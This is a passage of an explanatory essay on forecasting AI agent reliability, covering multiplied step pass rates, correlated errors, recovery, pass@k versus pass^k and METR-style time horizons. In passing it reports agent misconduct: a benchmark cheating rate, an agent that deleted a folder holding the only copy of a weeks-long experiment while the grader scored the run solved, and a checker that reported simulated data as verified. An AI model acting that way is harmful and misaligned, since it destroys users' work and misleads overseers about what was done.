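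The resulting forecasts also depend on the order in which the procedure combines forecasters. Behzad and colleagues used it to combine a larger set of forecasters, two at a time. On one set of income data, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146.

### Whether neural networks escape the problem

Some philosophers think deep neural networks avoid the reference class problem in some cases. A network can use thousands of features of each case, which in effect places the case in a very narrow class, and still predict new cases accurately because training tends to give irrelevant features little weight. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often make different predictions for the same cases, so training a network does not determine which class to use.

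This reply is strongest where results are hard to predict. Two networks that each mislabel 1% of pictures can disagree on at most 2% of them, but forecasters of support tickets can differ much more.

Disagreement between forecasters can also shrink without any correction procedure. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that if two forecasters each combine k separately trained models, the expected squared difference between their forecasts is at most four times the reduction in squared error from combining 2k models instead of k. If doubling the number of models would reduce the error by 0.001, the expected squared difference is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points. They prove similar results for neural networks when training finds nearly the best network of a given size.

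These results require both forecasters to learn from samples of the same source, a condition that the billing firm's 80% and 45% don't meet. The results don't require the forecasters to be accurate, so two forecasters can agree closely and both be inaccurate.

### A benchmark score and one high-stakes task

The billing firm can't use the procedure to choose between 80% and 45% for its migration, because it will see only one result. A success would favour the 80% forecast by 0.80/0.45, or about 1.8 to 1, and a failure would favour the 45% forecast by 0.55/0.20, or 2.75 to 1. Neither result would refute either forecast, and both would come too late to help with the decision.

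A company that had run the agent on several hundred billing migrations for other customers could use those results to correct its forecasts. The firm could ask for the company's record and get a success rate for a much more relevant class, though its own migration could still be unusual within that class.

Roth and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a man called Kasey is among the 1% of people on whom two corrected forecasters still disagree. They can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But because such people are rare, an institution can treat them with more care, for example by referring them to a panel of experts. The firm can't know whether its migration is a rare exception, but it has only one to worry about, so it can rehearse the migration on a copy of the database and have people who know the old billing rules review it.

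## Multiplying pass rates across steps: what the rule assumes

The billing migration has many steps, and people often forecast a long job by multiplying the success rates of its steps. *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents* (Jacobs, 2025) reports the engineer Utkarsh Kanwat's argument that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 20 steps only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) does the same calculation for 100 steps at 99% each and gets 36.6%.

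Benson's *How to reason about agent performance* (2024) connects the argument to benchmarks. In Benson's hypothetical example, a legal model that makes the right decision 90% of the time makes five right decisions in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Benson proposes an "N-fold hat trick" score, the probability that a model correctly answers N questions picked at random from a test. Anyone can calculate it from published results, and Benson suggests using it to judge how well agents would handle a chain of N tasks in the same subject.

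### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Each step has the success rate measured on the benchmark.
2. The steps are independent.
3. The job succeeds only if every step succeeds.
4. The agent never repairs an error.

Careful versions of the rule state some of these assumptions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives (1 − ε)ᴺ as the probability of a correct answer after N steps, assuming that each step fails independently with probability ε and that the answer is correct if and only if every step is. Benson says in footnotes that the calculation assumes independence and uses an average rate, and adds that real systems can detect errors and recover from them.

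The first premise is wrong for the firm, because its 80% is a rate for whole tasks and nobody has defined a "step". If one engineer divides the migration into five tasks, the rule gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. If another divides it into 20 smaller tasks, the rule gives about 1%. The job is the same, so 80% can't be the right rate for both sizes of task.

Using one average rate for unequal steps also makes the estimate too high. Suppose 19 steps each have a 99% success rate and one has a 19% success rate. The average is 95%, which gives an estimate of 36% for completing all 20 steps, but if the steps are independent, the true figure is 16%. One very hard step, such as working out an undocumented billing rule, can therefore reduce the overall success rate more than all the others together.

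Small errors in a step's estimated pass rate become large errors over a long chain. If an agent passes 95 of 100 trials of a step, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Multiplied over 20 steps, those two rates give overall success rates of 10% and 67%. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Benson writes that 90% success over 100 steps requires 99.98% per step, but the formula gives 99.89%.

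The forecast is too low when either of the last two premises fails. An agent may take a step that the job doesn't need, or notice a mistake and correct it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a simple model to show the effect of repairs. At each step, an agent with no unrepaired error has a 3% chance of making one, and an agent with an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of ruining the job. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of jobs have not been ruined after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, the figure is about 60%. The product rule assumes that the first error ruins the job, so it gives 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

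### The correct product

Multiplication itself is sound if each factor is the right probability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact formula, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

Pr(all n steps succeed) = Pr(step 1 succeeds) × Pr(step 2 succeeds | step 1 succeeded) × … × Pr(step n succeeds | all earlier steps succeeded)

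This holds no matter how the steps depend on one another. One minus each factor is the hazard rate at that step, the chance that the step fails if no earlier step has failed.

Suppose the firm rehearses a three-step migration 100 times, letting the agent continue to the end even after a failure:

| Step | Successes in all 100 rehearsals | Rehearsals with no earlier failure | Successes in those |
|---|---|---|---|
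| Match old tables to new ones | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Convert the records | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Rewrite the billing programs | 80 | 72 | 66 |

The agent completed all three steps in 66 of 100 rehearsals. Each step succeeded 80% of the time overall, and multiplying those rates gives 0.8³, or only 51%. The correct factors are the pass rates for each step among rehearsals that had passed every earlier step. These are 80/100, 72/80 and 66/72, and their product is 66%.

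Each factor needs its own reference class. For the third step, that class is rewrites of billing programs that start from tables and records this agent has already migrated correctly. A benchmark can't supply the pass rate for this class if its designers prepared the starting point of every task. The agent's converted records may be correct but awkwardly arranged, which would make the next step harder than the designers' version, or they may be arranged in a way that is easy for the agent to use.

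This difficulty disappears in some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates a model's step rate on a disk-moving puzzle by testing a random sample of steps, assuming every earlier step was correct. This is the conditional rate the formula requires. The testers can prepare the inputs themselves because every agent follows the same known strategy, so a correct history leads to one known arrangement of disks. A database has many acceptable arrangements, so the firm would have to let the agent produce its own arrangement.

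Even then, measuring the later factors takes many rehearsals, because only those with no earlier failure count. If each factor is 90%, about 12 of 100 rehearsals would pass the first 20 steps, and the firm would have to estimate the rate for step 21 from those 12.

The formula gives the probability that every step succeeds. This equals the job's probability of success only if every step is necessary and errors can't be fixed. Lin and colleagues describe a way to drop that condition by counting a step as a success whenever the run could still end well after it, so that a mistake the agent can still fix does not count as a failure. The product then equals the job's probability of success by definition. However, an observer can't tell for certain during the run whether it could still end well, and estimating that is as hard as the original forecast.

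### Two percentages that do not chain

Joining two statistical syllogisms requires the same care. Suppose 80% of an agent's patches pass a project's tests, and the project merges (accepts into its code) 90% of the human-written patches that pass. The share of the agent's patches that will pass and be merged is 80% times the merge rate among the agent's passing patches. The 90% is a rate for human patches, so using it to get 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, assumes that the project merges the agent's passing patches at the same rate. If the project merges only half of them, the share is 40%. The two percentages alone are compatible with anything from 0% to 80%.

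The firm can't learn how often the project merges the agent's passing patches by pooling them with human ones. If the project merges 90% of all passing patches and the agent wrote a tenth of them, the project could be merging every human patch and rejecting every one of the agent's. To apply the overall rate to the agent's patches, the firm has to assume that the project merges passing patches at the same rate whether a human or the agent wrote them. This assumption needs evidence, because METR's maintainers rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

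The earlier calculation that 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 of migrations would be sound was valid because it assumed that 95% of this agent's passing migrations are sound. In practice, the hard part is finding that percentage.

### What dependence does to the product

For two steps with the same overall success rate p, the chance that both succeed is

p² + c

where c is the covariance of the two outcomes. Covariance is positive if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, negative if one tends to fail when the other succeeds, and zero if they are independent. With each step's overall rate fixed, positive dependence therefore raises the chance that both succeed. The reason is easiest to see in 100 runs of two steps that each succeed 80 times:

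| How failures fall | Both succeed | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Never in the same run | 60 | 40 | 0 |

There are 40 failures in every row. When they fall in the same runs, they spoil fewer runs.

Multiplying accurate step rates can still give a badly wrong probability that every step succeeds. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one toss of a fair coin decides whether each of two steps succeeds, so each has a success rate of 50%. If heads makes both succeed and tails makes both fail, the chance of two successes is 50%. If heads makes only the first succeed and tails only the second, the chance is zero. Multiplying the rates gives 25% in both cases.

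In chains of three or more steps, knowing how each pair of steps is related is not enough to determine how often the whole chain succeeds. Suppose every run of a three-step chain has either exactly one success or three, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. Each step then succeeds half the time and any two steps are independent, but all three succeed in a quarter of runs, twice the one-eighth obtained by multiplying their pass rates. If every run instead has either no successes or exactly two, again with equally likely patterns, the steps have the same pass rates and any two are still independent, but all three never succeed together.

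A safe rule for longer chains is that the product of overall rates is too low, or at best exact, if every step is at least as likely to succeed after a clean run as it is in general. Lin and colleagues show that this effect can grow along the chain. If q is a step's success rate after a clean run, p its overall rate and R the chance of getting that far without a failure, then

q − p = r × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

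where r is the correlation between the step's success and a clean run so far. Take p = 0.95 and a weak correlation of 0.1. If 95% of runs are clean so far, q is about 95.5%. If only 40% are, q is about 97.7%, because the clean runs are now a more select group. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), for instance, the product predicts that 35% of chains of 20 tasks will succeed and the observed rate is 72.7%, though lenient grading of the chains may explain part of the gap.

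### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

The step pass rates alone limit the chance that all n steps succeed. That chance can't be higher than the lowest step rate, because all the steps can succeed only when that step does. It also can't be lower than the sum of the rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure chances.

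For 20 steps at 95% each, the rates sum to 19 and n − 1 is also 19, so the chance of passing every step can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Multiplying the rates assumes the steps are independent and gives 36%. At 99% per step, the range is 80% to 99%, and multiplying gives 82%.

The lower limit can be enough for a decision. The firm should use the agent if its chance of success is above 60%. If each of 20 steps fails less than 2% of the time overall, the chance that at least one fails is below 40% no matter how the failures are related, so the agent is worth using. The firm still has to measure those rates on steps like its own.

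### An error in "Beyond pass@1"

Many people have the opposite intuition, that correlated errors make a long chain less likely to succeed than the product suggests. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, offer a mathematical argument for it. In an appendix, they consider T steps that each fail with probability ε, where the failures of any two steps have a positive covariance c. They state that

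Pr(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − cT(T − 1)/2)

so a higher covariance lowers the ceiling on success. They write the covariance as a correlation term times ε².

A two-step example shows that this is false. If each step fails with probability 0.1 and the correlation term is 1, then c = 0.01 and the ceiling is exp(−0.21), or about 0.811. But the chance that both steps succeed is 0.9² + 0.01 = 0.82, which is above the ceiling.

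The appendix correctly shows that correlation makes the number of failures more variable, but its conclusion about success doesn't follow. In 100 pairs of steps, there are 20 failures on average with or without the correlation. If the steps are independent, 81 pairs have no failures, 18 have one and 1 has two. With the correlation, 82 have none, 16 have one and 2 have two, so the extra variability also means more pairs without failures.

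Khanal and colleagues go further in their discussion, claiming that correlation makes the chance of failure grow at least as fast as ε multiplied by an exponential in the number of steps. That can't hold for long tasks, since the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. They also advise developers to prioritize reducing the correlation over reducing the error rate. But in the two-step example, removing the correlation without changing the error rates would lower the chance of success from 0.82 to 0.81.

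One error can raise the risk of the next. Suppose the first step fails 10% of the time, and the second fails 10% of the time after a success but 50% of the time after a failure. The second step's overall failure rate rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 14%. The chance that both steps succeed is still 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the same as if errors did not spread, because the 50% rate applies only to runs in which the first step has already failed.

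Spreading errors therefore do not lower the chance of success any further if the first error already ruins the job. They matter when the agent could have recovered, because they make it less likely to repair its first mistake and more likely to add others. They also make failures more damaging. A migration fails whether it corrupts one table or fifty, but the firm would much rather lose one.

Khanal and colleagues also report that, for most of the models they tested, success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. Positive correlation between errors is a poor explanation for this shortfall. More likely, long tasks contain harder steps, or an agent becomes less reliable late in a job even when nothing has gone wrong. In either case, the pass rate measured on short tasks is wrong for the steps of long ones.

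### Repeating one task and drawing several

Multiplying pass rates can also give the wrong probability for separate attempts that don't form a chain. The correct probability depends on whether the attempts are at one task or at different tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the agent has a 0.2 chance of success on three-quarters of tasks and a 0.8 chance on the rest, for a mean of 0.35.

If someone draws three tasks at random and the agent attempts each once, it passes all three with probability 0.35³, or 0.043. If someone draws one task and the agent attempts it three times, the probability is

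0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 0.134

which is three times as high. The attempts at a given task are independent, but before the first attempt nobody knows which kind of task it is. One success is evidence that it is the easier kind and raises the chance of a second from 0.35 to 0.54.

Benson's hat trick score is correct for questions drawn at random, because the random draw makes the outcomes independent. But the steps of a migration all involve the same database and old programs, so a single misunderstanding can affect many of them.

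Two common measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If ρ is a task's success probability, then across a population of tasks

pass^k = average of ρᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

In the example, pass^3 is 0.134 and pass@3 is 0.614. Calculating them from the mean alone would give 0.043 and 0.725, which understates the agent's consistency and overstates the usefulness of retries. Both errors occur whenever success probability varies across tasks.

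In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times from a fresh start. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts. If every task had that success probability, the model would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Much of its failure rate therefore came from particular tasks, and a customer whose task is among the reliable ones will rarely see a failure.

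Other models were much less consistent. Kimi-K3 passed 57.4% of attempts, only nine percentage points below Claude Opus 5, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but every time on only 10.9%, so it could solve most tasks but not reliably.

Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. Khanal and colleagues say that GPT-4o, an older model, has a pass@1 of 61% and a pass@8 of 25% on retail tasks. A model's chance of succeeding at least once can't fall when it gets more attempts, so the 25% must be pass^8.

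The right measure depends on how a firm uses the agent. If it runs the same billing job every month and every run must work, it needs pass^k. Pass@k is relevant if the firm can run the agent on several copies of the database, identify a copy that came out right, and keep it. Neither measure gives the chance of getting through k consecutive steps of a single job, because each of the k attempts starts the job afresh.

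### Counting failures without assuming independence

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, even if the uses aren't independent. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark would mean about four cheats on average in 100 similar chances, even if the cheats came in clusters.

The probability of a week with no cheating depends on how the cheats are grouped. If the 100 chances to cheat were independent, that probability would be 0.959¹⁰⁰, or about 1.5%. At the other extreme, the agent might cheat at every chance in 4.1% of weeks and never in the others. The average would still be 4.1 cheats a week, but 95.9% of weeks would have none.

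If each failure costs a firm a fixed amount to correct, it can budget from the expected number alone. But a firm that could survive four cheats in a week and not 100 needs to know whether many are likely to happen in the same week, as they could if one unusual instruction in a shared prompt caused cheating in every task.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates failure rates by sending a model the same prompts many times and treating each response as an independent trial. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation, since server conditions could affect many responses at once, and warns that margins of error based on it may be too narrow. Calculating the expected number of failures doesn't require independence, but it does require a failure rate from the right reference class. A rate measured on deliberately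 harmful prompts doesn't predict the number of failures in a week of ordinary office work.

### The lottery paradox

Someone can make a similar mistake without multiplying probabilities. Suppose an engineer checks each of the migration's 20 steps and finds that each very probably worked. The engineer believes that step 1 worked, that step 2 worked and so on, and concludes that the whole migration worked. That conclusion may be unreasonable even though each belief behind it seems reasonable.

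Kyburg's lottery paradox is the extreme case. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. But someone who believes that each ticket will lose, and believes whatever follows from those beliefs together, must believe that none will win.

The lottery is a chain with the worst possible dependence under the limits above. A winning ticket counts as a failure, and failures never coincide because only one ticket wins. The 1,000 losing probabilities sum to 999, which equals n − 1, so the lower limit is zero, and this is the true probability that every ticket loses. Multiplying as if the tickets were independent would give 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The same would be true of a migration whose 20 steps each succeed 95% of the time if exactly one step failed in every run.

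Kyburg's solution was to let people believe each statement without believing that all of them are true. The engineer may then accept every line of the progress report and still doubt that the migration worked. Pollock's view of lottery tickets implies that the engineer should believe only that each step very probably worked. David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, makes Kyburg's position look less strange. An author who has checked every statement in a book may reasonably believe each one and also believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere.

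In practice, both solutions mean that a standard of proof suited to one step is too low for the whole job. If the firm wants to be 95% sure that all 20 steps worked and knows nothing about how their failures are related, the steps' failure chances can add up to at most 5%. Split equally, that allows 0.25% per step, so the firm needs to be 99.75% sure of each one.

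## What measured chains of steps show

Several research groups have measured how often agents complete single steps and how often they complete whole chains. In most cases, the product of the step success rates was lower than the measured success rate for the whole chain.

### Twenty subtasks, alone and in a chain

*APIFlow-Bench* comes from Postman, which makes tools for connecting programs to web services. Its tests run on 13 simulated services, each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a live reading. An agent can attempt a subtask in isolation or work towards it from the start of the storyline. Postman ran 19 models five times on each version.

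The 35% prediction and the 72.7% result mentioned earlier are for GPT-5.5, which passed 94.9% of the subtasks when each was attempted alone (0.949²⁰ is about 0.35). Its attempts at 20-subtask chains covered only 11 services, so the 90% confidence interval for the 72.7% is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but all of it is above 35%. Two of the 11 services had a full chain that no model passed, and without them GPT-5.5's rate rises to 88.9%.

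Raising one average to the 20th power ignores differences between services, so Postman also multiplied each model's own pass rates on each service's subtasks. For the nine services that at least one model could finish, the predicted success rate for 20-subtask chains was 41.4%, averaged over all 19 models, while the observed rate was 74.4%. For two-subtask chains, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%.

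One of Postman's explanations for the gap is lenient grading. A chain passes if its final answer, its final state and any earlier results the grader needs for later subtasks are right, and few subtasks depend on earlier ones. Half of the passing runs on 20-subtask chains made 14 tool calls or fewer, so agents probably skipped some subtasks. Skipping could account for the whole gap. If 20 equal success rates multiply to 41.4%, each is about 95.7%, and at that rate an agent would complete seven independent subtasks about 73% of the time, which would be enough if only seven of the 20 were necessary. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to multiply 20 rates for a job like these, but it doesn't show how often an agent completes 20 steps that are all necessary.

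Postman's other explanation is that a model that handles a service's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones too. If so, the gap is real evidence that steps succeed together. But the more careful comparison uses separate rates for each model and service, so it already allows for some models being better at some services. The correlation would have to arise within single attempts, for example if an agent works out a service's login system early and then gets it right throughout. Postman's figures don't separate this effect from the effect of the grading.

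The failures were concentrated in two of the nine services. Models passed the full chain 4.2% of the time on one and 17.9% on the other. On the remaining seven, the rate calculated from the published counts was about 92%, nearly the same as the 92.9% for subtasks attempted alone. The overall average of 74.4% is therefore a poor forecast for any of the nine. On the two difficult services, the agents usually left the service in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer.

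### A product that depended on the grading

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a "milestone method" for estimating an agent's success rate on tasks it rarely completes. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 runs to produce one success. The milestone method splits the task into subtasks, starts the agent on each one as if it had finished all the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. If there are three subtasks and the agent passes each 10% of the time, 100 runs of each would produce about ten successes per subtask and an estimate of about one in 1,000. The method doesn't assume the subtasks are independent, because it measures each success rate with the earlier subtasks already completed.

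Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested whether the product of an agent's subtask success rates matches its success rate on the whole task. They used ten tasks in which each subtask depended on the one before, and ran the agent 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each subtask. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the product was accurate, and the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the product was consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks.

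Only the definition of success changed, which means the product was too low because agents reached correct answers without passing every milestone in order. A list of milestones allows for only one order, even when a task can be done in many, as a crossword can. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to be larger in less sequential work, such as fixing a large program with several faults. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old, but a stronger agent may well find more routes that the milestones leave out.

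DeepMind's researchers also had a method for tasks that agents could not complete even with milestones. A human expert goes through the agent's proposed actions, from most to least likely, and picks the first useful one. If that is the ith action on the list, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). That factor is 1/2 even when the agent's first proposal is right. After ten such steps the estimate is one in 1,024, even though the agent might have completed all ten without help. Both methods were meant to reveal dangerous abilities, and underestimating those is worse than overestimating them.

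### Errors that come in clusters

Researchers have to look inside the runs to see whether errors cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs by a range of models, mostly on programming or command-line tasks. Each step in those two groups is labeled right or wrong, and people checked the labels. A step is wrong if the agent's decision was a mistake given the evidence it had at the time and led the run away from a solution.

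In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. A toy model shows how much this matters for a chain. Suppose each step depends only on the step before it, and let w be the long-run share of wrong steps. Then

w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w

which gives w ≈ 0.048, or an average step accuracy of 95.2%. The 20th power of 0.952 is 37%. But an agent that starts from a correct step and makes no errors always faces the lower error rate, so its chance of 20 right steps in a row is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

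| | Software tasks | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a right step (measured) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (measured) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average step accuracy (toy model) | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| Average accuracy to the 20th power | 37% | 9% |
| Chance of 20 right steps from a correct start | 54% | 34% |

Rahman and colleagues write that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The measured rates alone don't establish this, because they pool easy and hard tasks. For example, 90% of runs could be on easy tasks, where 1% of steps are wrong, and 10% on hard tasks, where 40% are wrong, with steps independent within each run. In the pooled data, a step would still be wrong about 33% of the time after a wrong step and 3.5% of the time after a right one. Average step accuracy would be 95.1%, almost the same as in the toy model, but about 74% of runs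 would have no errors in 20 steps.

Both effects are probably present in the real data. An AI judge that read the runs traced 42% of the mistakes in the first third of a run to earlier mistakes, and 61% of those in the last third. If mistakes cause more mistakes, the billing firm gains a lot by catching the first one. If some tasks are just hard, catching one mistake helps less, because the agent will soon make another, unrelated one.

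### How often agents recover

An agent can also succeed after making a mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software tasks and 19% in computer use. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in their reasoning 76% of the time, but a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents noticed that something was wrong more often but had less feedback to help them fix it.

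These rates raise the forecast for a 20-step job considerably. In the toy model, 54% of software runs have no errors, and if 72% of the other 46% recover, about 87% succeed, compared with the 37% from multiplying average step accuracies. For computer use, the same calculation gives 46%, compared with 9%. The 87% and 46% are probably too high, because they count every error-free run as a success, whereas about 43% of the failed runs had no single step at which they went wrong. Rahman and colleagues also describe their recovery results as directional, since they come from smaller samples.

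The billing firm can partly choose which of these two situations its agent works in. If it writes a program that calculates every customer's bill from both databases and lists the differences, the agent gets the kind of feedback that lets software runs recover from errors. But feedback can't help with a step that nobody can undo. In one of the runs, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find. The grader scored the run as solved, although the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

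Wang and colleagues, whose model of repairs appeared in the previous section, also studied agents that don't recover. They had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent assigned to check the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

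Agents responded to trouble in 34 of these runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough for it to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so a restart from that point would have repeated it.

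None of this gives a recovery rate, because the sample contains only failed runs and so excludes any in which an agent made a mistake, corrected it and finished the job. The 88% describes only how failed runs go wrong, so it is compatible with agents recovering from most of their mistakes. No one annotated the runs independently to check the AI model's annotations, but in the runs that had an earlier human label for the faulty step, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

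### From a half-life to a declining hazard

Most data on long jobs record only whether a run succeeded, so researchers have also looked at how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a curve for each agent to predict its chance of success from the time a human expert would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the expert time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

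Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If a task is a chain of necessary subtasks, and the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, then its hazard rate is constant and its success decays like a radioactive substance. With a 50% horizon of T, the chance of completing a task of length t is

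2^(−t/T)

so doubling the length squares the probability. This is the product rule again, with minutes in place of steps.

If the hazard is constant, an agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the typical ratio at roughly five. People's results didn't fit a constant hazard either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but the squaring rule gives 0.4%, so the prediction was further off than Ord reported.

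Ord has since dropped the idea. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one number to the half-life formula, the shape k:

2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A shape of 0.7 would reproduce the fivefold ratio between METR's two horizons. With a 50% horizon of two hours, the curves compare as follows:

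| Task length | Half-life (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 85% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |

A lower shape means better results on long tasks and worse results on short ones. The billing firm needs a 60% chance of success to use the agent, and the shape hardly matters for that decision. An agent with a two-hour horizon reaches 60% at 88 minutes on the half-life curve and at 78 minutes with a shape of 0.7. The shape matters more for the $20,000 backup, which is worth buying unless the chance of success is above 96%. The agent reaches 96% at seven minutes on the half-life curve and at two minutes with a shape of 0.7.

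The curves differ even more at higher reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. Ord leans towards the Weibull as more plausible in principle but concludes that nobody knows what length of task agents can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result.

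### Why the hazard can fall when no task gets safer

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining hazard even if agents don't grow more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. Most of those are on hard tasks, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones, and only 24% of them fail in the second hour. The rate then falls to 19% in the third hour and 16% in the fourth, although the hourly chance of failure on each task hasn't changed.

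METR's results contain a mixture like this. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few trial runs of one such task would help show which group it belongs to.

The curves also compare separate tasks of different lengths rather than following single runs over time, so they can't show directly how the risk changes during a run. Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progress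 from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Neither the half-life nor the Weibull formula allows for such a flat stretch.

### Claims that success falls faster than the product

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that most agents can't detect and reverse an early error, a problem it calls the "no-recovery bottleneck", so the chance that a long run stays free of errors falls faster than under a constant hazard.

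That doesn't follow, because the ability to recover from errors can't affect how long a run goes before its first one. Success can fall faster only if later steps are riskier than earlier ones even when no error has occurred yet.

The evidence that Albayaydh and colleagues cite uses several different rates, and most of it doesn't test the claim:

- METR's 2025 results show near-perfect success on tasks under about four minutes and less than 10% on tasks over about four hours. These are rates for whole tasks, with no step rate to multiply. A half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, gives 95% at four minutes and 6% at four hours, so a constant hazard fits these figures quite well.
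- On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. The rate here is the share of plans that meet one constraint. Any product of such rates would also be much lower than each of them, and the review doesn't calculate one.
- Web agents that completed 40% to 50% of tasks with a short history completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. This compares whole-task rates under two conditions.

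The web result is the best evidence of the three. It suggests that a long record of earlier work can make an agent less reliable, often because the agent loses track of its goal or repeats the same actions. The hazard for such an agent rises as it works, so a forecast for a long job based on the step success rate from short tasks would be too high. The firm can check for this by giving the agent one of the migration's late steps twice, once from a fresh start and once at the end of a long, error-free rehearsal.

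So a product of per-step rates can be too high or too low, depending on where the rates come from. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on such tasks.

### What a time horizon can tell the firm

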